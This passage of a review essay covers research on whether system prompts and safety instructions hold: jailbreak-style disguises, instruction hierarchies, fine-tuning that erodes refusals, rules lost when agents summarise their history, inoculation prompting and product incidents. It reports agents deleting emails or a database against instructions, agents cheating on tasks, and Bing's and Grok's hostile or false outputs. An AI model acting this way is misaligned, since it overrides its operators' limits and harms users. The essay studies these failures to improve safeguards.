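| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5% |

The first three models are open-weight, and none of the 20 open-weight models in the study reached 90%. The best commercial models of 2025 did much better, but Lei and colleagues still got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-topic coding question by disguising it further, and they withheld the details.

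An operator can also lose this protection by switching models, even if the prompt stays the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and older model than Claude Opus 4.1, refused only 8% of the plain off-topic questions. A company that moved its agent from Opus 4.1 to Haiku to save money would have lost most of the instructions' effect on such questions.

Lei and colleagues then tried adding a short reminder after each user message. One version, which directed the model back to its system prompt, raised Llama-3.3's score from 54% to 95% but lowered Gemma-3 27B's from 64% to 51%, because Gemma began refusing most of the questions it was supposed to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got worse for the same reason.

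Because the off-topic questions were harmless, the scores are better evidence of how well a model respects an operator's limits than of whether it would help someone do harm. Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that its other safeguards may fail too. That is plausible, but a model could reasonably treat a stray arithmetic question as less serious than a request for a prescription, and developers train models separately to refuse dangerous requests.

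### Rules taken from real products

Real system prompts usually contain several rules. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share customised versions of ChatGPT, and from HuggingChat, a similar service. They counted an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt, where a guardrail is a rule specific enough for a judge to mark an answer as a pass or a fail. Many guardrails, such as a rule to reply only in English, had nothing to do with safety.

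Their benchmark, RealGuardrails, uses 14 of these prompts in two sets of tests. In the 239 handwritten cases, a user makes an ordinary request that either fits the rules or clearly conflicts with them. For example, a user tells a sales-email assistant to write to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. The other 504 cases fill the conversation with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to draw the model away from its instructions. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched the researchers' own on 94% of a sample they marked by hand.

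GPT-4o passed 65% of the handwritten cases and 55% of the distraction cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, passed 83% and 82%. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons, but it passed only 47% of the handwritten cases, slightly fewer than DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. In tests by Lei and colleagues, most Qwen-3 models did worse in reasoning mode, but the 30-billion-parameter version improved from 65% to 89%. Reasoning probably helps only when training has also taught the model to follow its system prompt.

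Mu and colleagues found that models could fail to follow rules even without pressure from the user. They added between one and 20 simple rules to the prompt for a text adventure game, each requiring the model to produce a particular piece of text under a particular condition. The rules didn't conflict, and nobody tried to mislead the model. Every model they tested could follow a few rules reasonably well, but pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules approached 20. An operator who adds a new safety rule after every complaint may therefore make the model less likely to follow the existing ones.

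They also tested a way to strengthen a system prompt while the model is running. The software computes the probability of the next token x twice, with and without the system prompt C, and exaggerates the difference. With u for the user's message, the adjusted score is

log P(x | u) + γ · [log P(x | C, u) − log P(x | u)]

A γ of 1 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and a higher value gives the system prompt more influence. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate from 47% to 58% on the handwritten cases and from 62% to 79% on the distraction cases. It did little for a version that Mu and colleagues had already trained to follow system prompts.

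### Direct contradictions

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested what happens when the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions. They combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. A program checked which instruction the answer satisfied. They also ran each pair with the two instructions swapped, so that a model's general tendency to write short answers wouldn't be mistaken for obedience.

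The six models, which included GPT-4o and a Claude model, followed these instructions 75 to 91% of the time when there was no conflict. When there was a conflict, the average share of answers that obeyed only the system prompt ranged from 10% for Qwen to 46% for GPT-4o mini. Telling the model that it must always follow the system's rule helped somewhat, and GPT-4o reached 64% on the simpler prompts. Larger models weren't reliably better, since GPT-4o averaged 41%, less than GPT-4o mini.

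These numbers look worse than they are, because some of the remaining answers satisfied neither instruction. In the 12% of cases where GPT-4o pointed out the conflict, it followed only the system prompt 48% of the time and only the user less than 1% of the time. In the rest it satisfied neither. *Security Steerability is All You Need* (2025) describes the same scoring difficulty, since models tend to address both requests or decline both. It therefore uses a system prompt that requires a mechanical operation, such as reversing whatever text arrives. If the output isn't the reversed text, the model has departed from its instructions.

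Formatting conflicts are also weak evidence of how models handle dangerous ones. A model that writes four sentences because the user asked for a short answer harms nobody, and its developer may have trained it to accommodate such requests. Geng and colleagues still show that putting an instruction in the system prompt gave it little authority in these models. If a safety instruction held better, that was probably because the models had separate training to avoid harm.

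Pressure against safety instructions can also come from the model's situation. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models worked as agents in fictional companies and had a reason to act against their employer, such as a plan to replace them. Explicitly prohibiting harmful actions made them less common but didn't eliminate them.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers responded to conflicts like these by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy like the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2024. They ranked the provider's system message above the user, and the user above text returned by tools such as a search engine. OpenAI later added the operator between the system message and the user.

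Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the set of answers that the i-th source would accept, starting with the highest-ranked source. The model should narrow the set one source at a time:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one answer, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model ignores a user's request for the PIN because it can't comply without breaking the rule. It still follows a request to reply in French, which is compatible with the rule.

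Training a model to follow the hierarchy makes safety instructions harder for users to override, but it doesn't supply missing ones. If an operator forgets to forbid something, a user's request for it doesn't conflict with the operator's message, so under the hierarchy the model should comply unless OpenAI's own rules forbid it.

Mu and colleagues showed that small models could learn to respect system prompts from a fairly small set of examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations based on real system prompts, then on pairs of good and bad answers to the same message. The pairs produced most of the improvement on RealGuardrails. The model's pass rate rose from 47% to 67% on the handwritten cases and from 62% to 81% on the distraction cases, putting it ahead of GPT-4o mini.

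OpenAI's later method uses reinforcement learning, which can go wrong in several ways. A model may fail a test because the task was too hard rather than because it ranked the instructions wrongly. It may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, or to refuse anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore used simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or producing valid JSON, a standard data format. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

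The conflicting messages came from a second model, which had no safety guardrails. It proposed a message, checked whether the model in training gave in, and revised the message within a fixed budget. The attacks became harder to resist during training because the attacker always targeted the latest version of the model.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and compared it with the original:

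| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| People actively trying to break the rules | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten cases | 82% | 89% |
| RealGuardrails, distraction cases | 88% | 95% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Operator against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against operator | 86% | 86% |

When the system prompt contained a safety policy, the share of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained helpful. Its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%, as did a score for how much users like its style, from 46% to 40%.

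The last row of the table matters most for careless operators. Training made the model better at resisting users, but not at following the provider's rules when an operator's instructions conflicted with them. Those rules are the remaining safeguard when an operator writes a bad prompt, and in this test the model failed to follow them in about one conflict in seven, both before and after training.

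*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels by adding a layer for each user's saved settings between the operator and the user's message. The model then has to learn which level takes priority in each of the ten pairs that can conflict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) attributes failures to the model giving too much internal weight to the user's request, even though the system prompt is still present. This would fit Geng's results, in which models that could follow a rule dropped it once the user disagreed.

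Training may also have covered too narrow a range of conflicts. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's goals from the constraints on how to achieve them. They found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between goals. When they trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B, on such conflicts, the models followed the instruction hierarchy significantly better on a wide range of realistic tasks that hadn't appeared in training. Adding the new examples to the existing sets also helped.

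Chen and colleagues think these examples are worth including even though they don't resemble typical use. Their result is also a reason to be cautious about good scores, because a model can do well on the kinds of conflict its developers thought of and still handle another kind badly. Tests have similar gaps. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), an earlier test of instructions hidden in tool output gave models a prepared record of tool calls instead of letting them choose and run the tools. An agent in real use makes those choices, and each one changes what it reads next.

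### Whether regulators can rely on the text

System prompts are easy to read, which makes them attractive to regulators. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump issued in July 2025, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors may disclose their system prompts as part of their evidence of neutrality. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published the same month, asks developers of the most advanced models to give evaluators a specification of how the model should behave, including its system prompt.

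Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, argue that such policies assume that a reader can tell from a prompt what its author intended and that the model will behave accordingly. They reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory claims about nearly everything system prompts are supposed to achieve. They warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a vendor satisfies the regulator with a well-written prompt without anyone verifying how the model behaves.

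The review collects what researchers claimed and doesn't measure how often prompts work, so it is fairly weak evidence on its own. The experiments strengthen the argument. Lei and colleagues gave every model the same reminder, which raised Llama's score by 41 points and lowered Gemma's by 13, so a regulator could not have predicted either result from reading the reminder alone.

In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (2026), an article for Tech Policy Press, the same three researchers apply this to proposals for a US regulator of advanced models. They argue that approving a prompt's text would certify the developer's intentions, not the model's performance. A developer could also show the regulator an acceptable prompt while fine-tuning the model to behave differently.

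They do see some value in disclosure. A record of past versions can show who changed an instruction and why, and may reveal a gap between a company's public promises and its practice. They want regulators to ask for test results as well as the prompt's text. The tests would cover different languages, deliberate attacks and needless refusals, and would be repeated whenever the prompt or its setting changes.

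The European code is closer to this than the American order, because it gives the prompt to people who will test the model. Neumann and colleagues still fault it for not requiring a log of changes or a new evaluation after an update. The code also doesn't cover instructions that operators add later, so a regulator could approve a developer's prompt without ever seeing the one that an operator's customers get.

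### Average compliance and determined users

Nearly all of these experiments report the share of test messages on which the model followed its instructions. This average is a reasonable guide to careless use if the test messages resemble what ordinary customers write. An operator can then multiply the failure rate by the number of conversations and decide whether the expected number of failures is acceptable.

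A determined user doesn't send average messages. If an instruction fails on a share f of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Guo and colleagues reported a 0.7% rate of unsafe behaviour after training. At that rate, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Mistral refused all 175 requests, but that result is still compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 1.7% on requests of the same kind. It doesn't measure how the model would respond to kinds of requests that the researchers didn't try.

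Real attempts aren't independent, because the user can learn from each refusal and the model's earlier answers stay in the conversation. Lei and colleagues measured the effect of those earlier answers with a human resources agent. They gave each model a disguised off-topic question it was known to accept, then asked other off-topic questions in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% on plain off-topic questions and from 69% to 3% on disguised ones. Mistral 24B still refused nearly all the plain questions, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%.

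This is roughly what Wolf and colleagues' mixture argument predicts. A user who gets past the instructions once may therefore find the next attempt much easier. A test that starts a new conversation for every question can't detect this effect.

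## Experiments in which ordinary use removes a safety condition

A safety condition can also disappear when nobody is trying to get around it, and researchers have reproduced three ways this can happen. A company may weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on the company's own harmless data. An agent may leave out a rule when it summarises its history to save space. A developer may write a system prompt that happens to resemble one from the model's training, which brings back behaviour that the training had suppressed.

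### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

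| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Training made only one pass through each dataset. Each model had the same system prompt before and after, so the change came from the weights. Llama-2-chat 7B lost the good default behaviour it had shown in Zheng and colleagues' test after one pass through harmless data.

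The objective used in fine-tuning helps explain this. For examples made up of a system prompt s, a user message u and a desired answer a, fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

Σ −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

The sum covers only the customer's examples, so if none of them contains a refusal, the formula doesn't penalise the model when it stops refusing. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with staying harmless. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally did more damage to the model's safety.

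They give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high school students. The company trusts the original safety training, takes no further precautions and doesn't notice that the new version is less safe. Screening the training data wouldn't have helped, because it contained nothing harmful.

Adding safety examples to the data helped only partly. With 250 examples of harmful requests and safe answers mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the original rate.

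Somewhat newer models have the same weakness. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, though training on harmful data reduced safety more. The paper's method, which tries to preserve the internal structure behind refusals, kept much more of the safety and still gave competitive maths results. These are small open-weight models, so the size of the effect may differ in the largest commercial ones.

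The most extreme figure comes from models that process sound. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from single digits to as much as 87%. That was a worst case, because the researchers filtered the harmless recordings instead of taking a random sample. The fine-tuned models could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them.

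*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a similar explanation for text models, in which fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that produces refusals. Other researchers attribute the loss of refusals to a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive training settings or the mathematical shape of the training objective. If the model can still recognize harm, restoring the refusals may be fairly easy, but someone first has to notice that they are gone.

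### A remedy that depends on the prompt

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that much of the damage depends on whether a safety prompt was present during fine-tuning and during use. They fine-tuned Llama-2-chat 7B on GSM8K and then gave it 400 direct harmful requests, using Meta's published safety prompt for the model.

| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Harmful answers | Maths problems solved |
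|---|---|---|---|
| not fine-tuned | no | 2.75% | 20.3% |
| not fine-tuned | yes | 0% | 6.5% |
| no | no | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| no | yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |
| yes | no | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| yes | yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |

Fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it afterwards worked best. Lyu and colleagues called this strategy "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". It kept harmful answers at about 1% and preserved most of the improvement in maths. It also worked with two other safety prompts.

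The setup in the last row, which includes the safety prompt in both training and use, gave the highest rate of harmful answers in the table. A conscientious developer might well choose it. Developers commonly use the same prompt in both because a mismatch can hurt performance, and including the safety prompt both times looks like extra caution. One possible reason for the result is that the model learns from thousands of maths answers to comply with whatever follows the safety prompt, so the prompt no longer makes it cautious. Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism well.

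The remedy assumes that whoever deploys the model puts the safety prompt in front of every request. If they forget, the rate of harmful answers rises from 1.1% to 11%, which is four times the rate before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar gap, with 4.5% harmful answers with the prompt and 22.75% without it.

Ordinary use can remove the safety prompt in several ways. The engineer who fine-tunes the model may not be the person who writes the product's system prompt, and the weights file includes no note that the prompt is needed. Another team may reuse the model for a different product without it. An operator may delete the prompt because it causes needless refusals.

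Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data makes the model less dependent on a safety prompt, but only for requests like those in the examples. Lyu and colleagues tested this with requests that began as maths problems and ended by asking for something harmful. A model fine-tuned with safety examples but without the prompt gave harmful answers to 14% of these requests. Adding the prompt when the model was used reduced this to 4%.

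### Instructions that fade in long conversations

An instruction can lose its effect just because a conversation runs long, without anyone deliberately fine-tuning the model. According to a review in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. They suspected that the system prompt has less influence as other text accumulates.

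In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each model investigated a fault in a fictional web application and read a policy file with eight rules near the start. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and the other five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After five to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules.

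Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included the incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost none of the rules at any conversation length. A company that monitored only the incident number would have concluded that Mistral's model was still following the policy.

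The amount of text predicted failures better than the number of turns did. Some trials also gave the models descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens. In the two models where Gamage checked, most of the effect came from the content of these descriptions rather than their length. Connecting an agent to more tools might therefore make it follow its rules less reliably, even in a fairly short conversation.

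The rules in this experiment were about formatting, which makes them easy to check but also easy for a model to treat as unimportant. Gamage expects rules such as "never disclose internal hostnames" to fade in the same way, but hasn't tested this. The models read the rules in a file, so the rules may have had less authority than they would in a system prompt.

Repeating the rules restored compliance, but someone has to keep repeating them. *DIAL* (2026) presents a way to adjust how strongly a model follows an instruction and includes a test with ten-turn conversations. When the instruction came only at the start, one version of the model lost the requested concept from the second turn onwards, even though its training had included long conversations.

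Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) models it as a random process that stays within bounds rather than a steady, inevitable decline. This is reassuring only if compliance settles at an acceptable level. For a rule about customer data, compliance in one report out of three would be too low.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

In a long conversation, the instruction at least remains in the text. An agent that works for hours can lose it altogether, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the history nears that limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

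Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested how context compaction affected an agent that managed an email inbox. The user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for instructions before acting. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. The software then compacted the history into a summary, and the user sent a short message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. After that message, the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

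The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in two of the 25 where it was still there (8%). When the user repeated the rule immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Keeping a rule in the text helps a lot but doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it.

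Chen (2026) got a similar result in *Governance Decay* with seven models and nine rules that a company might set. No model broke a rule while it was visible. After one summary, the models broke the rules 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Three judge models checked whether 81 of the summaries had kept the rule. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the cases where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it.

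Rules specific to one company, such as a spending limit or a ban on external email, became 50 percentage points less reliable after compaction, compared with six points for rules that matched the models' own safety training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. An agent that has lost its instructions still has the safety training in its weights, but that training doesn't include a company's rule that purchases over $100 need approval.

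Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue the work. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases after reading its own summaries, but in 53% after reading DeepSeek's. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for the summaries could therefore make an agent less safe without changing the agent. But Chen used very short summaries, and shorter ones lost more rules, so software that allows longer summaries should lose fewer.

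*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied more capable models on tasks that took hours. In one task, the agent had to rebuild an existing program but was not allowed to copy it, use the internet or build on the original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first summary, two after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. A rule dropped from one summary can't return in the next, so the losses build up.

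GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5, even though the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues think that models keep what is needed to continue the task, and an agent can continue without the rules about what it mustn't do. The usual wording of summary instructions may encourage this, since *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that most of the 29 it examined from widely used agent systems ask for decisions and next steps.

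The missing rules didn't explain the cheating in these runs, because the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first summary. An agent that loses a rule may then break it, and how often this happens depends on the task and the model.

Estimates of how many rules survive summarization vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long histories, often near the beginning and unrelated to the rest of the text, and found that summaries kept only 17% of them. Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in 44 real coding sessions, which is probably closer to everyday use of coding agents. But while those summaries lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, they lost 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

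Training a model to rank the operator's rules above the user's requests can't protect a rule that is no longer in the text. Storing the rules outside the summary works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any constraints into a separate list and attach the list to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints and raised compliance in a two-choice test from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Chen's version reinserted the exact rule after each summary, adding about 47 tokens. It reduced violations to zero, and agents still completed 99% of the actions the rules allowed.

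Some software already preserves the system prompt during compaction, and Chen found that rules placed there were not lost. But a user who types "don't touch the database" halfway through a session puts the rule in the part of the history that the software summarises.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also use conditioning during training to stop a model from picking up bad behaviour. In inoculation prompting, they train the model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model.

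*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learns both habits. If every training example begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the model still learns to use capitals but answers in English when the prompt is removed.

The more serious use is against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. For instance, a model trained to write insecure computer code may express hostility towards humans in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause this, with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. When they then tested the models without the prompt, the wider misbehaviour had almost disappeared. The models still wrote insecure code,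 since the prompt had targeted only the general malice.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method in four settings. In one, models learned to write code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. Requesting such code in the training prompts made the models less likely to produce it later, without much loss of the skills the researchers wanted. Prompts that produced more of the bad behaviour before training also protected better against it.

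The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the bad examples less surprising. Let C be the inoculation prompt, q a question and H a bad answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad answers raises P(H | q). With C in front of the question, P(H | C, q) is already fairly high, so training changes the model's general character less, and P(H | q) stays low. Tan and colleagues found that prompts had to describe the behaviour to work, and that a similar prompt that didn't mention it gave no protection.

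Users of an inoculated model have to avoid certain prompts, whereas Mistral's customers had to include a text to get the safer model. Avoiding the exact training prompt isn't enough. Tan and colleagues had already found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could produce broad misbehaviour in an inoculated model, even though it had never appeared in training and didn't ask for such behaviour.

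*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined this more closely in GPT-4.1. A model trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt looked safe in the standard test, which has no system prompt, but misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. According to the summary of this work in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), even prompts that meant the opposite of the training prompt could trigger the behaviour. An operator whose system prompt warns the model not to be malicious might therefore cause the misbehaviour.

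Misbehaviour under the original prompt is weaker evidence than misbehaviour under the harmless prompts, because the original prompt openly asks for malice and an ordinary model might comply too. Two other remedies have the same problem. Mixing harmless data into the training and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards can both make a model look safe in standard tests while leaving some misbehaviour that appears in the right context.

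*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a more distinctive training prompt, containing an invented token with no ordinary meaning that nobody would type by accident. In one test, all three new prompts still increased misbehaviour, although none contained the token. Replacing the token with English synonyms, or negating the training prompt, often increased misbehaviour too, but the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

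The dangerous prompts follow at least some pattern. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* compared the model's internal states across prompts, just before it answered. Prompts that brought back more of the behaviour produced states closer to those from the inoculation prompt. A developer might be able to use this to find risky prompts before release, but would have to compute the states for prompts that operators haven't written yet.

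Inoculation still seems worthwhile, because a model that misbehaves under some prompts is better than one that misbehaves under all of them. But a developer who tests an inoculated model without a system prompt sees it under the condition in which it looks best. Most operators will write a system prompt, and they won't know which prompts to avoid.

### How likely each failure is, and who would notice

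Careless users are most likely to remove a safety condition by losing an instruction, because they only have to keep working until the software summarises the session. Fine-tuning is less common because it takes data, money and some expertise, but a developer who fine-tunes on ordinary data has a good chance of weakening the model's refusals. The risk of accidentally triggering suppressed behaviour is harder to estimate, because nobody has measured how often ordinary system prompts trigger it. This can happen only if someone trained the model on bad examples and did not fully remove the resulting behaviour.

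A provider that hosts the model is in the best position to detect damage from fine-tuning. It can give the model the same harmful requests before and after training and refuse to deploy a version that has become much worse. Qi and colleagues recommend a safety audit of this kind. A provider can't run one on an open-weight model that a customer has downloaded and fine-tuned privately.

A lost instruction is harder for the provider to notice. If the agent's software runs on the customer's computer, the provider receives a shorter text that looks like any other request and contains no trace of the missing rule. A misuse classifier probably won't help, because deleting an email is dangerous only if the user has prohibited it. In Salle and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well on their tasks however often the software summarised their history, so a lost rule doesn't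 necessarily show up as worse performance. The customer is more likely to find out from the missing emails. Providers that run compaction on their own servers could preserve the rules automatically.

A provider that uses inoculation knows which prompt it used and can test many similar ones before release. A misuse classifier may also catch some of the output if the behaviour returns. But a company might inoculate a model during its own fine-tuning and then sell it to others, who would have no way of knowing the training prompt.

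## Incidents in products that relied on written instructions

Written instructions have also failed in products the public was using. Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile in long conversations in 2023. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after an update brought back some old instructions. That same year, a coding agent deleted a company's database during a declared freeze on changes. The companies responded differently, and a remedy for one failure often wouldn't have prevented another.

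### Bing's rules in long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine, with a built-in chatbot, to testers from a waitlist. OpenAI supplied the model, and Microsoft, as the operator, wrote a system prompt that it called the metaprompt. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the software sent this prompt to the model with each user message, along with the recent conversation and the top search results.

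Testers soon got the chatbot to reveal its rules. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted one that called the rules "confidential and permanent". BGR reported that Microsoft confirmed the rules were real and described them as "part of an evolving list of controls".

The rules didn't keep the chatbot civil. When an Associated Press reporter asked about its past mistakes, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying him to a 1990s murder (the agency's account is in NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*). It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he didn't love his spouse. Roose later said that he couldn't sleep.

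The metaprompt was still reaching the model during these conversations. According to *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week of testing, the trouble came in sessions of 15 or more questions, because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone. The copying would be expected under Wolf and colleagues' mixture argument, since an angry exchange is evidence that the next reply will be angry too.

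Microsoft then limited testers to five turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic and the software cleared the conversation, so the model received the next message with the metaprompt but without the earlier argument.

This limit wouldn't have stopped all the hostility, because the Associated Press found the chatbot defensive after only a handful of questions. Microsoft also relaxed the limit quickly, allowing six turns after complaints (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*) and 20 by the end of March (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*, 2023). Twenty turns is longer than the sessions that had first caused trouble, so by then Microsoft must have been relying on something else.

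By April, its protections included classifiers that checked users' messages and the model's answers. They could withhold an answer or change the subject. A check of this kind may already have been running in February, when the Associated Press reporter saw a toxic answer appear on screen, then get replaced within seconds by a fun fact about a cereal mascot.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic output. He thought it bizarre that Microsoft had removed those guardrails. It isn't clear that Microsoft removed anything, but ChatGPT was built on similar technology and was far less likely to insult people than Microsoft's chatbot. This suggests that the metaprompt was a poor substitute for whatever OpenAI had done.

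Microsoft had also received a warning in November 2022, when a user in India complained on its support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune couldn't verify the replies, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok answers people publicly on the social network X, so a bad reply can reach many readers before anyone removes it. xAI develops the model and runs the product. In 2025, it blamed changes to Grok's instructions for three incidents.

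In February, users discovered that someone had altered Grok so that it wouldn't name Elon Musk, the head of xAI, in answers about who spreads misinformation (PolitiFact). *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes a deleted post, apparently about this case, in which Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that an employee had pushed a change "that they thought would help without asking anyone at the company". If so, the careless user in this case worked at xAI.

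The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X to require a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked theory, in replies to unrelated questions. It stopped within a few hours and many of the replies were deleted, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

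xAI said that whoever made the edit had circumvented its review process. It promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). But it didn't explain how one person could have made the change or why nobody had noticed at first, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the person was careless or malicious.

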